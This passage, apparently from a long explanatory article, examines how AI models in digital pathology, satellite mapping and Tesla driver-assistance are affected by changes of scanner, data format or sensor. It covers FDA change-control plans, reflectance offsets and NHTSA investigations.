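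All three samples were near the cut-off on at least one scanner, but not all were near it on both. (The FDA does not print the raw-score cut-off, but in its clinical results Low scores end at 30.0 and High scores begin at 30.1.) The FDA marks samples close to the cut-off as borderline, and it did not mark sample 27 as borderline on the Philips or sample 25 on the Leica. Sample 30 moved furthest, by 8.7 points, although its 15 Philips scores had a standard deviation of only 1.5. A laboratory with only the Philips would have had no reason to doubt that result, so rechecking borderline scores would not have caught it.

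Part of the difference is systematic. The Leica score was lower for 39 of the 50 samples, and 1.4 points lower on average. As with the mammography machines, a separate threshold could correct some of this. A Leica cut-off of 28.2 would return samples 26 and 27 to the High group without changing any other sample's usual group, but it would be rash to trust a cut-off fitted to a 0.2-point gap in 50 samples. No Leica cut-off can return sample 25 to Low without also moving samples 28 and 30 to Low, because the order of these three samples differs between the scanners.

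We can't tell from these data which scanner was right, because the FDA gives no outcomes for the 50 samples. It does give outcomes for a separate clinical study of 1,271 patients, but doesn't break them down by scanner. In that study, the estimated risk of the cancer spreading to distant organs within five years was 0.9% in the Low group and 8.7% in the High group, so a doctor might well treat the two groups differently.

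The study deliberately included six borderline samples, so 6% is not a forecast for ordinary patients. But scores near the cut-off are common in practice. In the clinical study, 364 of the 1,271 patients (29%) scored between 25 and 30.

### The plan for further scanners

Along with ArteraAI Breast, the FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a manufacturer make listed changes after passing listed tests. Artera's plan lets it add other FDA-cleared scanners and file formats. For each addition, Artera must update the upload page and have its software check the metadata in the new scanner's files and, if necessary, convert them to the format the model expects. It must also confirm that the update does not affect scanners already in use. If the new scanner passes, Artera adds it to the product's labelling.

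Each new scanner goes through the same validation process that Artera used for the Philips. The plan contains test protocols and acceptance criteria, but the FDA's public summary includes neither. The summary gives no minimum number of samples and no limit on how many may change risk group. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a scanner would pass if 3 of 50 samples changed risk group, or whether the test compares the new scanner with an old one at all. If the criteria cover only repeatability on the new scanner, samples 26 and 27 would pass on the Leica even though it put them in the opposite risk group from the Philips.

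The precedent is ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA (2025) authorised in a letter of 31 July 2025 together with a plan for adding scanners. The FDA's summary describes a similar study, with 52 samples at three laboratories, but only on the Philips scanner. According to a copy of that summary hosted by Innolitics, the coefficient of variation reached 6.1% for the raw score and 12.3% for the ten-year risk of metastasis, which the software derives from the score and which doctors see for Low and Intermediate patients. A tolerance that seems strict for the raw score can therefore allow too much variation in the risk on the patient's report.

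The prostate plan covers scanners, and the breast plan extends the approach to file formats. The prostate summary also mentions acceptance criteria without stating them. Artera described the prostate plan as a way to add scanners without further premarket submissions. However, the FDA's letter requires Artera to submit a new application if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that amounts to a major change in the product's intended use.

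Advance authorisation seems reasonable here, because rescanning is cheap and the change is narrow. Keeping the criteria secret is harder to defend, because a hospital that buys a newly added scanner has to trust that the limit is sensible. A single published figure for discordance would let the hospital judge for itself.

### Research on rescanned slides

Researchers have now built public collections of rescanned slides. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and aligned the images. They took ten regions from each slide, which gave 480 tissue samples and 2,400 images.

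They first plotted the images' colours and features without using the pairing, and the five scanners overlapped heavily because variation between tissues hid the variation between scanners. They then measured how far each image lay from the Leica Aperio AT2 image of the same tissue. The scanners separated clearly in the features, which came from a general-purpose image network. The scanners also separated in colour, except for the GT450, which comes from the same manufacturer as the AT2. Variation between tissues could also hide a real change when a laboratory compares unpaired old and new images.

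Ryu and colleagues also trained a model to outline cancer, the tissue around it and background. They measured agreement between scanners by the Dice score, which is 100 when two outlines coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. The ordinary model averaged 84.9 across the ten possible pairs of the five scanners, but only 75.6 on the worst pair. The worst pair's score is more useful to a laboratory than the average, because the laboratory will replace one particular scanner with another.

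Altering the style of the training images and penalising the model whenever its outlines changed as a result improved agreement. The best version reached 90.3 on average and 85.4 on the worst pair, and accuracy on a separate set of annotated images also rose slightly. But when the penalty was too strong, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had begun to give trivial answers that were the same for every style. For example, a model that labelled everything as background would produce identical outlines on all five scanners and so score perfectly on agreement.

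Many newer pathology products rest on foundation models, which are large networks trained on large numbers of slides without being built for one diagnosis. A foundation model turns each piece of an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a smaller model makes the medical prediction from the embeddings. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 foundation models and found that all of them were sensitive to some extent to differences such as laboratory procedure and scanner hardware, although developers had hoped that such broad training would make scanners matter less.

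Carloni and colleagues scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and used five foundation models to predict whether each tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, information that helps doctors choose a drug. The coefficient of variation of a specimen's prediction across scanners averaged between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the foundation model.

The proposed remedy, ScanGen, is an extra training step for the smaller model. It pulls together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and pushes apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. The variation fell for all five foundation models, by between 8% (Gigapath) and 69% (Phikon). AUC rose slightly for all five, from a range of 0.73–0.82 to 0.74–0.84. Training on more types of scanner helped, up to about five. Adding similar scanners helped little, and the worst-performing combinations most often included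 both Leica Aperio models.

Unlike the crude count of 3 in 50, these percentages don't show how many patients would get a different answer, because Carloni and colleagues set no decision threshold. They calculated the variation on logits, a scale on which a predicted probability of 50% is zero, and divided it by the average logit. A specimen with an average close to zero can therefore have a very large coefficient even if its predictions barely differ.

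### Closer embeddings and safer decisions

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, October 2026) presents SlideRuler, a method for laboratories that have no rescans of their own and cannot retrain a foundation model. SlideRuler corrects the embeddings from a single scan, using the rest of the slide as a reference.

To correct for the scanner when the model assesses one region of a slide, SlideRuler takes nine other regions of the same slide and finds the most similar tissue for each in a bank of images from a reference scanner. It measures how far each of the nine lies from its matches and takes the median. A formula learned earlier from rescanned slides uses that median to predict how far the scanner has displaced the region being assessed, and SlideRuler subtracts that displacement.

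Hou and Huang tested the correction on SCORPION with two foundation models. When the training data included the new scanner, the average distance between a region's embedding and that of the same tissue on the reference scanner fell by 38.5% for one model and 21.1% for the other. When they excluded that scanner from training, the reductions were 25.6% and 16.3%. Over 90% of the improvement remained when they took the nine reference regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, so most of the benefit depended little on the particular slide. For one of the two models, a simpler correction that ignored the other regions brought the embeddings even closer.

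A reduction in distance is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the decisions are safer. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers and the risk score depends only on the second. A new scanner shifts the embedding by (4, 1), a distance of about 4.1, and so raises the score by 1. A correction then reduces the shift to (0, 2), which roughly halves the distance but doubles the error in the score. If the score is v·z + b for an embedding z, a shift δ changes it by v·δ, which the length of δ alone does not determine. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a correction can reduce the distance by improving many that a particular diagnosis does not use.

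A correction can also remove real biological differences. If cancer and a particular scanner both make nuclei look darker, subtracting the scanner's apparent effect may subtract some of the cancer's. Hou and Huang acknowledge this and state that smaller distances do not establish that predictions are preserved. They had hoped to test the method on prostate biopsies, but at most six patients met the requirements for training, below their minimum of ten, so they did not compare cancer grades. In simulated data, the correction cut the share of cases that changed grade from 56.7% to 15.7%. They also built an optional check that withholds a correction when the evidence for it is too weak. On SCORPION, the check withheld every correction, and the reported results come from running the method without it.

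Measures of embeddings have misled researchers in practice. Carloni and colleagues plotted the embeddings from each of their five foundation models, and in four plots the images clustered by scanner. The fifth model, UNI, seemed free of the problem, yet its predictions varied between scanners about as much as the others'. An older example comes from Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*. The task was to find dividing cells in breast tumours, and the measure was F1, which combines the share of dividing cells that the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. F1 averaged 0.683 for models trained on the same scanner and 0.325 for models trained on one other scanner. A standard measure of the distance between the two sets of images did not reflect the drop. (The scanners had imaged different tumours, so some of the drop may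 not be due to the scanner.)

The most direct evidence on thresholds comes from *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, November 2026). Gao and colleagues trained small, fast networks to imitate large foundation models at recognising dividing cells, using 150 breast cancer cases from three scanners and holding back one scanner at a time for testing. On the unseen scanner, these networks ranked cells slightly better than a small network trained without a foundation model, with an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894 against 0.872. But at the threshold chosen on the other scanners, F1 for the simpler of their two designs did not reliably improve. The scores had shifted while keeping their order. Gao and colleagues cite the same pattern in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson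 and colleagues, 2026), where AUC was largely stable on rescanned slides while the predicted probabilities shifted.

Gao and colleagues repair the small network by adding one constant to all its scores, which in effect moves its decision threshold. They choose the constant that makes the scores agree as closely as possible with the large model's on unlabelled images from the new scanner. With the best of the large models, this raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, as much as choosing the threshold with the correct answers would have. Five images were nearly enough to get this gain. The large model scored 0.814, so the better threshold closed less than half of the gap between the two models.

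They also tested the anonymous reviewer's objection to aligning mammography scores. At a single threshold, alignment amounts to flagging the same share of cells on the new scanner as on the old one. This worked nearly as well as their own repair when dividing cells were about as common as before, but its F1 was 0.06 to 0.08 lower than the repair's when they resampled the data so that dividing cells made up 20% or 60% of the total. Methods designed for the opposite problem, a change in prevalence with no change of scanner, did worse. On one scanner, where 35% of the cells were dividing, those methods estimated 4% to 9% because they treated the scanner's effect on the scores as a shortage of dividing cells.

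The repair depends on using a large model as a guide, and that model's threshold must still work on the new scanner. UNI's threshold did not, and using UNI as the guide raised F1 only from 0.716 to 0.720.

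## Satellite images: new instruments and new data formats

Many maps of crops, forests, floods and fires come from AI models that process satellite images. Much of the imagery comes from two public sources, the European Sentinel-2 satellites and the American Landsat series, which began in 1972. Both record the ground in several bands, each covering a range of wavelengths. Some bands are in the near-infrared, which people can't see.

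Space agencies replace aging satellites and revise image file formats. In January 2022, a format revision raised the pixel values in Sentinel-2's files, although the satellites had not changed. This re-encoding is the mildest kind of change to an input path, and subtraction can reverse it. A new satellite measures light differently, and a formula can correct only part of the difference.

### An offset of 1,000

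Sentinel-2's files store reflectance, the share of sunlight that the ground reflects, as whole numbers. Until 2022, a stored value of 4,000 meant a reflectance of 0.4. The European Space Agency (ESA) processes the images with numbered versions of its software, called baselines. According to ESA's *Level 2A Algorithms and Products*, baseline 04.00 began on 25 January 2022 and shifted the values in all bands by 1,000. Users now have to subtract the offset before they divide:

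reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000

ESA made the change because processing sometimes produces slightly negative values over very dark surfaces. The old format could not store negative numbers, so ESA's software raised them to the lowest permitted value and lost the information, as a Sentinel-2 technical manager explained on ESA's user forum (Jan, in *[INFO] Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*).

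The offset strongly affects the vegetation index that many crop and forest maps use, (NIR − red)/(NIR + red), where NIR is the near-infrared value. Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red. A field with stored values of 4,000 and 400 has an index of 3,600/4,400, or 0.82. In the new format, the same field has values of 5,000 and 1,400, and forgetting the offset gives an index of 3,600/6,400, or 0.56.

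The offset cancels in the top half of the fraction but counts twice in the bottom half. If S is the sum of the two original values, the index shrinks by a factor of S/(S + 2,000), so dark surfaces suffer most. Three invented surfaces illustrate this:

| Surface | NIR | Red | Correct index | Index with the offset left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop field | 4,000 | 400 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Dark forest | 2,000 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
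| Bright grassland | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Adding 1,000 to every pixel moves the forest's index score from above the grassland's to below it. Because the offset changes the two scores by different amounts, no new threshold on the index would restore their original order. Subtracting 1,000 from every pixel restores it exactly.

The darkest pixels are an exception. A stored value of 0 means "no data" in both formats, so a pixel of exactly 1,000 becomes 0 after the subtraction, and software may then treat it as missing. marpet (2022) described this fault on the same forum. In another thread, *[BUG] SEN2COR 2.10 creates some weird 0-value pixels*, a user found lines of missing pixels in coastal water. Participants disagreed about the cause, but the developers of ESA's correction software said they had fixed the problem in official production from 6 December 2022, more than ten months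 after the format changed. Pixels below 1,000 become negative after the subtraction, and a model trained on the old files has never received negative values. To reproduce its old inputs, users must also raise these values to the old minimum.

### Missed and repeated corrections

Users had some warning. CESBIO, a French laboratory, complained in *Turbulences ahead for Sentinel-2 users* (2021) that the change was due by the end of October and that nobody had an accurate description of it. ESA then published sample files and postponed the change twice, the second time to help users adapt their software. Copernicus Australasia, a regional distributor of the data, warned its users of a high risk to their processing and products.

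Some users still missed the change or had trouble correcting for it. In April 2024, more than two years after the change, one user asked on a forum why vegetation indices for Brazil and the United States had been 0.1 to 0.2 lower in 2022 than in earlier years (*NDVI values are low after Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes in Jan 2022* (2024)). Another user, on ESA's forum, found that a bare-ground threshold set from fieldwork no longer suited the new images. Ticking the offset option in ESA's software didn't change the exported values, so this user subtracted 1,000 by hand but was unsure whether that was right. A third pointed out that ESA's printed formula had no brackets, so following it literally would turn a stored 5,000 into 4,999.9.

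*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making maps with AI, points out that none of these mistakes produces an error message. It also warns against correcting twice, since some suppliers remove the offset before they distribute the images. A user raised this concern about one image-reading tool in *Offset applying on Element84 products*. For the crop field above, a second subtraction gives values of 3,000 and −600 and an index of 1.5, which is easy to notice because it is impossible. But if the software also sets negative values to zero, the index is 1.0, which could pass for very dense vegetation.

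Sialelli and colleagues advise checking the baseline number in each file to see whether an image needs correcting. The image's date does not show this, because ESA had reprocessed its entire archive by 2024. Even images from 2016 now carry the offset if they come from ESA, while copies made before then do not.

A mistake of this kind probably explains an inconsistency in TerraMesh, a collection of more than nine million samples used to train TerraMind, a foundation model for satellite data. In *EO-VAE*, Lehmann, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that TerraMesh's Sentinel-2 images from before the change did not match those from after it. In a blog post, *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh*, Lehmann found that the average in each band was 722 to 966 lower in the later images. Lehmann concludes that nobody had harmonised the two groups, but an offset left in the later images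 would have made them higher. Lower values suggest that somebody either subtracted the offset twice from the later images, or subtracted it only from images dated after the change and left it in earlier images that ESA had reprocessed. Lehmann's repair adds 1,000 to every image from 24 January 2022 onwards. This makes the groups agree in either case, but in the second case all the images would be 1,000 too high.

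Lehmann and colleagues trained their own model on both the original and the repaired collection, and the repair made no statistically significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring for a model trained on one format and then given the other, because a model trained on a mixture of the two can learn to handle both.

In *PRUE*, Muhawenayo, Robinson and colleagues (2026) propose testing for this before deployment. They run a model on the same images prepared in several ways, for example with the offset left in or with 3,000 as the divisor, and measure how much its score changes. Their models outline farm fields, and the score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. An earlier model scored 0.68, and its score changed by 0.05 in their brightness test. Their own model, PRUE, scored 0.76, and its score changed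 by 0.00. They do not report the offset's effect separately from that of the other alterations.

Part of the improvement came from training on images with randomly altered brightness and size. Giving field edges more weight in the earlier model raised its score to 0.74 but also raised its sensitivity to brightness from 0.05 to 0.07, so higher accuracy alone did not bring robustness. Training a model to ignore brightness suits field outlines, which remain visible in a lighter or darker image, but it could harm flood mapping, where the darkness of water is part of the evidence.

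The US Geological Survey has changed how Landsat files store reflectance. The old files stored it in units of 0.0001. In the current collection, users multiply the stored value by 0.0000275 and subtract 0.2. Software written for the old files would read a true reflectance of 0.40 as 2.18. A simple range check would catch this error, because the value implies that the ground reflected more light than reached it. Missing pixels are harder to spot. Their old code, −9,999, stands out in any summary of the data, but the new code, 0, converts to a reflectance of −0.2 and can be mistaken for a dark pixel.

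Later Sentinel-2 baselines have also caused trouble. After baseline 05.11 was introduced, a user of an old release of ESA's software found that its cloud detector marked every pixel as cloud (*Idepix marks full image as cloud with processing baseline 05.11*). Nobody in the thread identified the cause. A participant with different settings got a normal result and recommended upgrading because ESA no longer supported the old release.

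### Bands that share a name

A new satellite may have a "red" band just as the old one did, but the two bands rarely respond to quite the same light. Engineers describe a band by its spectral response function, R(λ), which gives its sensitivity at each wavelength λ. If ρ(λ) is the reflectance of the ground, the band records roughly a weighted average:

band value = Σ ρ(λ)R(λ) / Σ R(λ)

Suppose an old satellite's red band takes 90% of its signal from red light and 10% from slightly longer wavelengths, while the new satellite's band takes in only red light. A leaf reflects 0.04 of the red light and 0.20 of the longer wavelengths, so the new band records 0.04 and the old one records 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.056. Dry soil that reflects 0.20 at all these wavelengths gives 0.20 in both bands. The difference between the two readings depends on the surface, so a single offset cannot correct it.

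Real differences are usually smaller than in this example, but they matter for long records. Sialelli and colleagues note that Landsat 8 and 9 have narrower bands than Landsat 5 and 7, to avoid wavelengths that the atmosphere absorbs, and that the difference in bands biases comparisons over time unless users correct for it. Researchers have published correction coefficients, but the US Geological Survey does not apply them to the images it distributes.

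NASA does apply a correction in its Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2 product, known as HLS, which aims to make images from the two programmes comparable as if one sensor had taken them. It corrects for the atmosphere and the viewing angle, masks clouds, and puts everything on a common grid of 30-metre pixels. It then adjusts each shared Sentinel-2 band to its Landsat counterpart with a straight line:

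adjusted reflectance = a × Sentinel-2 reflectance + b

To find a and b for each band, NASA calculated what each sensor would have recorded for 500 detailed spectra from scenes around the world (NASA's *Bandpass Adjustment*). The adjustment also accounts for differences between Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2B, although they carry the same type of instrument.

Converting the new satellite's readings to the old one's with a straight line leaves some error. In the invented example, the line is 0.9 × reading + 0.02. It is exact for the leaf (0.04 becomes 0.056) and the soil (0.20 stays at 0.20). Water that reflects 0.04 at every wavelength should stay at 0.04, but the line converts it to 0.056, which is 40% too high. The new satellite gives the same red reading for the leaf and the water, so no formula based on that reading alone can be right for both.

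Water reflects so little light that small differences in spectral response can cause significant discrepancies between Landsat and Sentinel-2, according to *A general spectral bandpass adjustment function (SBAF) for harmonizing landsat-sentinel*. A correction that works well on average over land may therefore work poorly over a lake or a flood.

HLS also leaves some bands unadjusted. NASA's *Product Content* lists Sentinel-2's near-infrared band B08 among these, so a user who calculates the vegetation index from B08 combines an adjusted red value with an unadjusted near-infrared one. HLS replaces Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels with 30-metre ones, so a model that depends on narrow features, such as the edges of small fields, needs new tests even if the colours match.

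### Flying the old and new satellites together

NASA's coefficients come from simulated pairs of measurements. Agencies can also collect real pairs by flying two satellites close together for a short time. In November 2021, the newly launched Landsat 9 passed beneath Landsat 8 on the way to its own orbit, so both recorded the same ground at nearly the same time. Sentinel-2C flew with Sentinel-2A before replacing it in January 2025.

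Landsat 8 and 9 normally pass over the same place eight days apart, long enough for a crop to grow or a flood to recede. Imaging a place with both satellites at nearly the same time holds the scene fixed, as scanning the same slide twice does.

Agencies use these flights mainly to compare measurements, so to check whether a flood model still works, a mapmaker has to run it on both sets of images and count the pixels that change from "water" to "dry". A flight of days or weeks covers only one season and may not include a large fire, so good agreement over summer cropland is weak evidence of agreement over snow or smoke.

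The opportunity also disappears if the old satellite fails early. Sialelli and colleagues mention the failure of Sentinel-1B, a radar satellite, which left significant gaps in the record. An agency can still compare a replacement with other working satellites, but not with the one whose images trained the model.

### Models on instruments they have not seen

A small satellite with a new type of camera usually has no predecessor to fly beside. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) tested an existing model in that situation. They shrank Prithvi, a foundation model trained on HLS images, to one-sixteenth of its size so that it would fit on a satellite's computer. They trained small add-on models to detect clouds and floods, using Sentinel-2 images for the clouds. They then tested the smaller model and its add-ons on images from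 Kanyini, an Australian satellite launched in August 2024. Kanyini's pixels are 75 metres wide, compared with 10 to 20 metres for Sentinel-2.

| Task | Measure | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying image tiles as cloudy or not | Accuracy | 39.8% | 97.2% |
| Outlining clouds | Mean IoU | 37.2% | 90.1% |
| Outlining floods | IoU for water | 72.9% | 86.5% |

To adapt the system, Du and colleagues kept the foundation model unchanged and retrained only the add-on models on labelled Kanyini images. They attribute the system's original failure on clouds mainly to the larger pixels, and also to differences in band response, calibration and noise. The system had been trained on harmonised data from two satellite programmes, but this evidently did not prepare it for images from a third.

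The flood results are harder to interpret. Before adaptation, the score for water was 8.5 points higher on Kanyini than on the earlier test images. Du and colleagues suggest that Kanyini's images may resemble the foundation model's training data more closely in this task. The Kanyini images also showed different places, so the floods may have been easier to outline. Adaptation then raised the score by almost 14 points, so a developer who checked only that the score had not dropped would have accepted many avoidable errors.

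Adapting a system to a new instrument requires labelled images from that instrument, which exist only after launch. Kanyini's operators lost contact with its camera in mid-2025, less than a year after launch, so Du and colleagues ran the adapted system on a copy of the camera and its processor on the ground. They also ran it on a computer aboard the International Space Station, but the camera there had a power fault, so they had to upload test images from the ground.

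Other researchers are building models that accept images from any sensor. EO-VAE, the model that led Lehmann and colleagues to examine TerraMesh, compresses satellite images and reconstructs them. Most networks have a first layer built for a fixed number of bands. In EO-VAE, a small additional network generates that layer from the wavelengths of the bands the user supplies, so the same model can take four bands or twelve. The idea comes from an earlier model called DOFA.

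A list of wavelengths does not include the pixel size, the noise, the full spectral response or whether someone has subtracted the offset. A model may accept a new sensor's images without interpreting them correctly, so it matters whether its developers tested it on an instrument absent from its training data.

Lehmann and colleagues tested EO-VAE mainly on images from the same two satellite programmes as its training data. In a further test, they used aerial photographs of the United States, which were not in that data. They kept EO-VAE fixed and trained a second model to predict the sharp aerial photograph from the blurrier Sentinel-2 image of the same place. The predictions scored 21.60 decibels, on a scale where higher means closer to the real photograph. Replacing EO-VAE with a compression model designed for ordinary colour pictures gave a score of 21.94, although that model could not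 use the near-infrared band. EO-VAE therefore worked on the new instrument, but its satellite training brought no clear gain in accuracy. The second model was trained on 2,417 pairs that included the aerial photographs, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work on a new instrument without such training.

The *PRUE* experiments don't settle this either. DOFA, one of many models tested, scored an IoU of 0.49 on field outlines, far below PRUE's 0.76. Muhawenayo and colleagues attribute the weak results of such foundation models to their coarse output, which has little to do with how they handle sensors. They also used PRUE to map fields across five countries, but every image came from Sentinel-2, so success there is useful evidence about new landscapes but little evidence about new sensors.

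### Floods and fires

A wrong vegetation index may distort crop statistics, and some satellite maps also guide emergency work. TerraDaily reports that US federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, rely on HLS for purposes including directing disaster aid.

The Sentinel-2 offset could cause errors in flood maps, depending on the threshold they use to identify water. These maps often use the index (green − NIR)/(green + NIR), because water reflects more green light than near-infrared. Flooded ground with stored green and NIR values of 600 and 200 has an index of 0.50, but only 0.14 if the offset remains. A threshold of 0.3 would then miss the flood. A threshold of zero would still detect it, because the offset shrinks the index without changing its sign.

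Burn maps commonly use an index that compares near-infrared with shortwave infrared, and show where it falls between images taken before and after a fire. An unburnt forest with values of 3,000 and 1,000 has an index of 0.50. If only the second image has an uncorrected offset of 1,000 in both bands, its index is 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. A rule that flags any fall of more than 0.1 would wrongly mark the forest as burnt.

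The International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", which supplies satellite images to emergency services, uses processing software that reads the offset from each file's metadata (Disasters Charter's *Sentinel-2*). This avoids the errors that can come from inferring the offset from an image's date. It could still fail if a supplier had already removed the offset without updating the metadata.

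A change of instrument can also cause errors at an earlier stage of processing. Some satellites use AI to discard cloudy images in orbit because they can send only a limited amount of data to the ground. Du and colleagues designed their cloud detector for this use and penalised false alarms more heavily in training, but on Kanyini its false-positive rate for cloud outlines was 43.1% before adaptation and 1.5% afterwards. A satellite that relied on the unadapted detector might delete clear pictures of a flood before the flood model, which worked fairly well on the new camera, could process them.

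## Cars: removing or replacing sensors

Carmakers can change a sensor partway through a production run, so two cars of the same model and year may have different sensors. Tesla removed radar from Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America from 27 April 2021 onward. Radar measures distance and relative speed from radio echoes, and it works in fog. Without it, Tesla's driver-assistance software had to estimate distance and speed mainly from camera images, an arrangement the company calls Tesla Vision.

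### Which endorsements lapsed

Tesla disclosed the change on 25 May. The next day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, said cars built from 27 April no longer had its check mark for four recommended technologies, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. These were forward collision warning, lane departure warning, crash imminent braking (the car brakes by itself) and dynamic brake support (the car adds force when the driver brakes too gently). According to The Drive, NHTSA split the 2021 models in its database into an "Earlier Release" and a "Later Release".

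Two other organisations followed on 27 May. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, said it would remove its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, from the newer Model 3. Consumer Reports, which tests products for its members, stopped listing the car as a Top Pick.

| | Endorsement withdrawn | Cars affected | Basis for restoring it | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
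| NHTSA | Check marks for four technologies | Model 3 and Model Y | NHTSA's own verification or the maker's data | Lane departure warning by 29 June 2021; the other three still missing that day |
| IIHS | Top Safety Pick+ | Model 3 | IIHS track tests in June | 29 June 2021 |
| Consumer Reports | Top Pick | Model 3 | The IIHS results | 29 June 2021 |

*Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* (Krisher, 2021) reported that the Model Y lost both awards too, which seems to be a mistake. IIHS had not yet tested the Model Y, and Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* mentions only the Model 3 losing its place. It is less clear when the 2021 cars regained NHTSA's other three check marks. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* (May 2026) reports that a Model Y passed all four of the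 original tests, but this applies to cars built from 12 November 2025.

People disagreed at the time about what a missing check mark meant. Consumer Reports took it to mean that the features were unavailable, and its advocacy chief warned that drivers might count on braking that wasn't there. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek (2021) that the features were active in every car and that NHTSA automatically removes the mark from cars with new hardware until it retests them. Tesla predicted on its website that "confirmatory testing" would restore the ratings within weeks, according to Teslarati.

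Musk seems to have been broadly right about the procedure, although NHTSA did not have to retest a car itself before recommending it again. In a letter to a carmakers' association about 2021 models, NHTSA offered to recommend any car whose maker supplied data showing that it met the test criteria. Consumer Reports asked Tesla what it had told the agency and whether it had delivered any cars without working features, but Tesla did not answer. NHTSA could have avoided much of the confusion by using different labels for "not yet tested" and "not fitted".

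### Old evidence lapsed by default

The endorsements lapsed because the evidence for them came from cars with radar, even though nobody had shown that the camera-only cars braked badly. The endorsements returned only when someone produced evidence about the new system. This puts the burden of proof on whoever changes the sensor, which is sensible when a failure could kill someone.

The lapse also affected only some ratings. IIHS's side-impact rating for the Model 3 comes from a 2019 car and applies to models up to 2024, with or without radar, because radar doesn't affect how well a door protects the driver. Similarly, NHTSA says in its letter that it expects its frontal, side and rollover ratings to apply to all versions of a model in most cases. It doesn't assume this for driver-assistance technology, and it asks carmakers to say where sensor systems differ.

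Because of this rule, buyers of the new Model 3 waited about a month for an independent test. Jake Fisher, who runs Consumer Reports' car testing, objected that they should not have had to wait. Model Y buyers waited until 21 December, when IIHS (2021) gave the car its Top Safety Pick+ award. That award covers only cars built after April 2021, according to IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model Y*, so in this case the version without radar has the endorsement.

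### What the retests measured

IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* gives results for both versions of the car. In each test the car approaches a dummy vehicle or pedestrian at a set speed.

| Test | Built before May 2021 (radar and cameras) | Built after April 2021 (cameras only) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided both times | Avoided both times |
| Child crossing, 12 mph | Slowed by 3 mph, then hit | Avoided |
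| Child crossing, 25 mph | Slowed by 5 mph, then hit | Avoided |
| Adult crossing, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided both times | Avoided both times |
| Adult walking along the road, 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Adult walking along the road, 37 mph | Slowed by 34 mph, then hit | Avoided |

IIHS first tested the camera-only Model 3 in June 2021 and gave it the same pedestrian rating as the radar version, "advanced". IIHS raised this to "superior" only after a later software update. The table therefore compares two software versions as well as two sensor sets, so it doesn't show that removing radar improved pedestrian detection. It does show that cameras alone were enough for these tests, which was the point in dispute in May.

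A car's build date doesn't reliably show which sensors its software uses. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla later turned radar off in older cars through a software update. The rating listed for a 2020 Model 3 comes from a configuration that the car may no longer use.

The tests were also narrow. None was run faster than 37 mph, and the pedestrian tests took place in daylight. Every test gave the car something to brake for, so a car that also braked when nothing was in its way could have earned full marks. In the terms used for breast screening, the tests measured sensitivity but not specificity. They also covered emergency braking, whereas the two NHTSA investigations described below concern the systems that drive the car from moment to moment.

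### Braking for nothing

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, after drivers complained of "phantom braking". According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead of them. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. The braking happened under cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, which still requires an attentive driver. NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents and no crashes.

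The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, citing the low hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. It found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the move to cameras alone.

That is suggestive, and a system that relies on cameras could plausibly mistake a shadow for an obstacle. But the rise in complaints began in November 2021, about six months after the change, and complaints also increased around a recall and press coverage. Tesla altered the braking software in February and March 2022. NHTSA received only 45 reports in 2024 and 19 in 2025, although radar had not come back, so cameras alone don't make frequent phantom braking inevitable. (Some owners may simply have stopped reporting it.)

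The 2021 model year includes cars built before and after 27 April, so NHTSA could have run a better test by comparing complaint rates for the two groups, as the Aberdeen researchers compared mammography machines before and after their update. NHTSA's closing summary doesn't include this comparison.

### Fog, glare and dust

The second investigation is still unresolved. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after reports of crashes in poor visibility with FSD engaged. On 18 March 2026, it closed that first stage and began an engineering analysis (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)). NHTSA must complete this analysis before it can seek a recall. The same document, the opening summary for the analysis, estimates that 3.2 million cars are involved.

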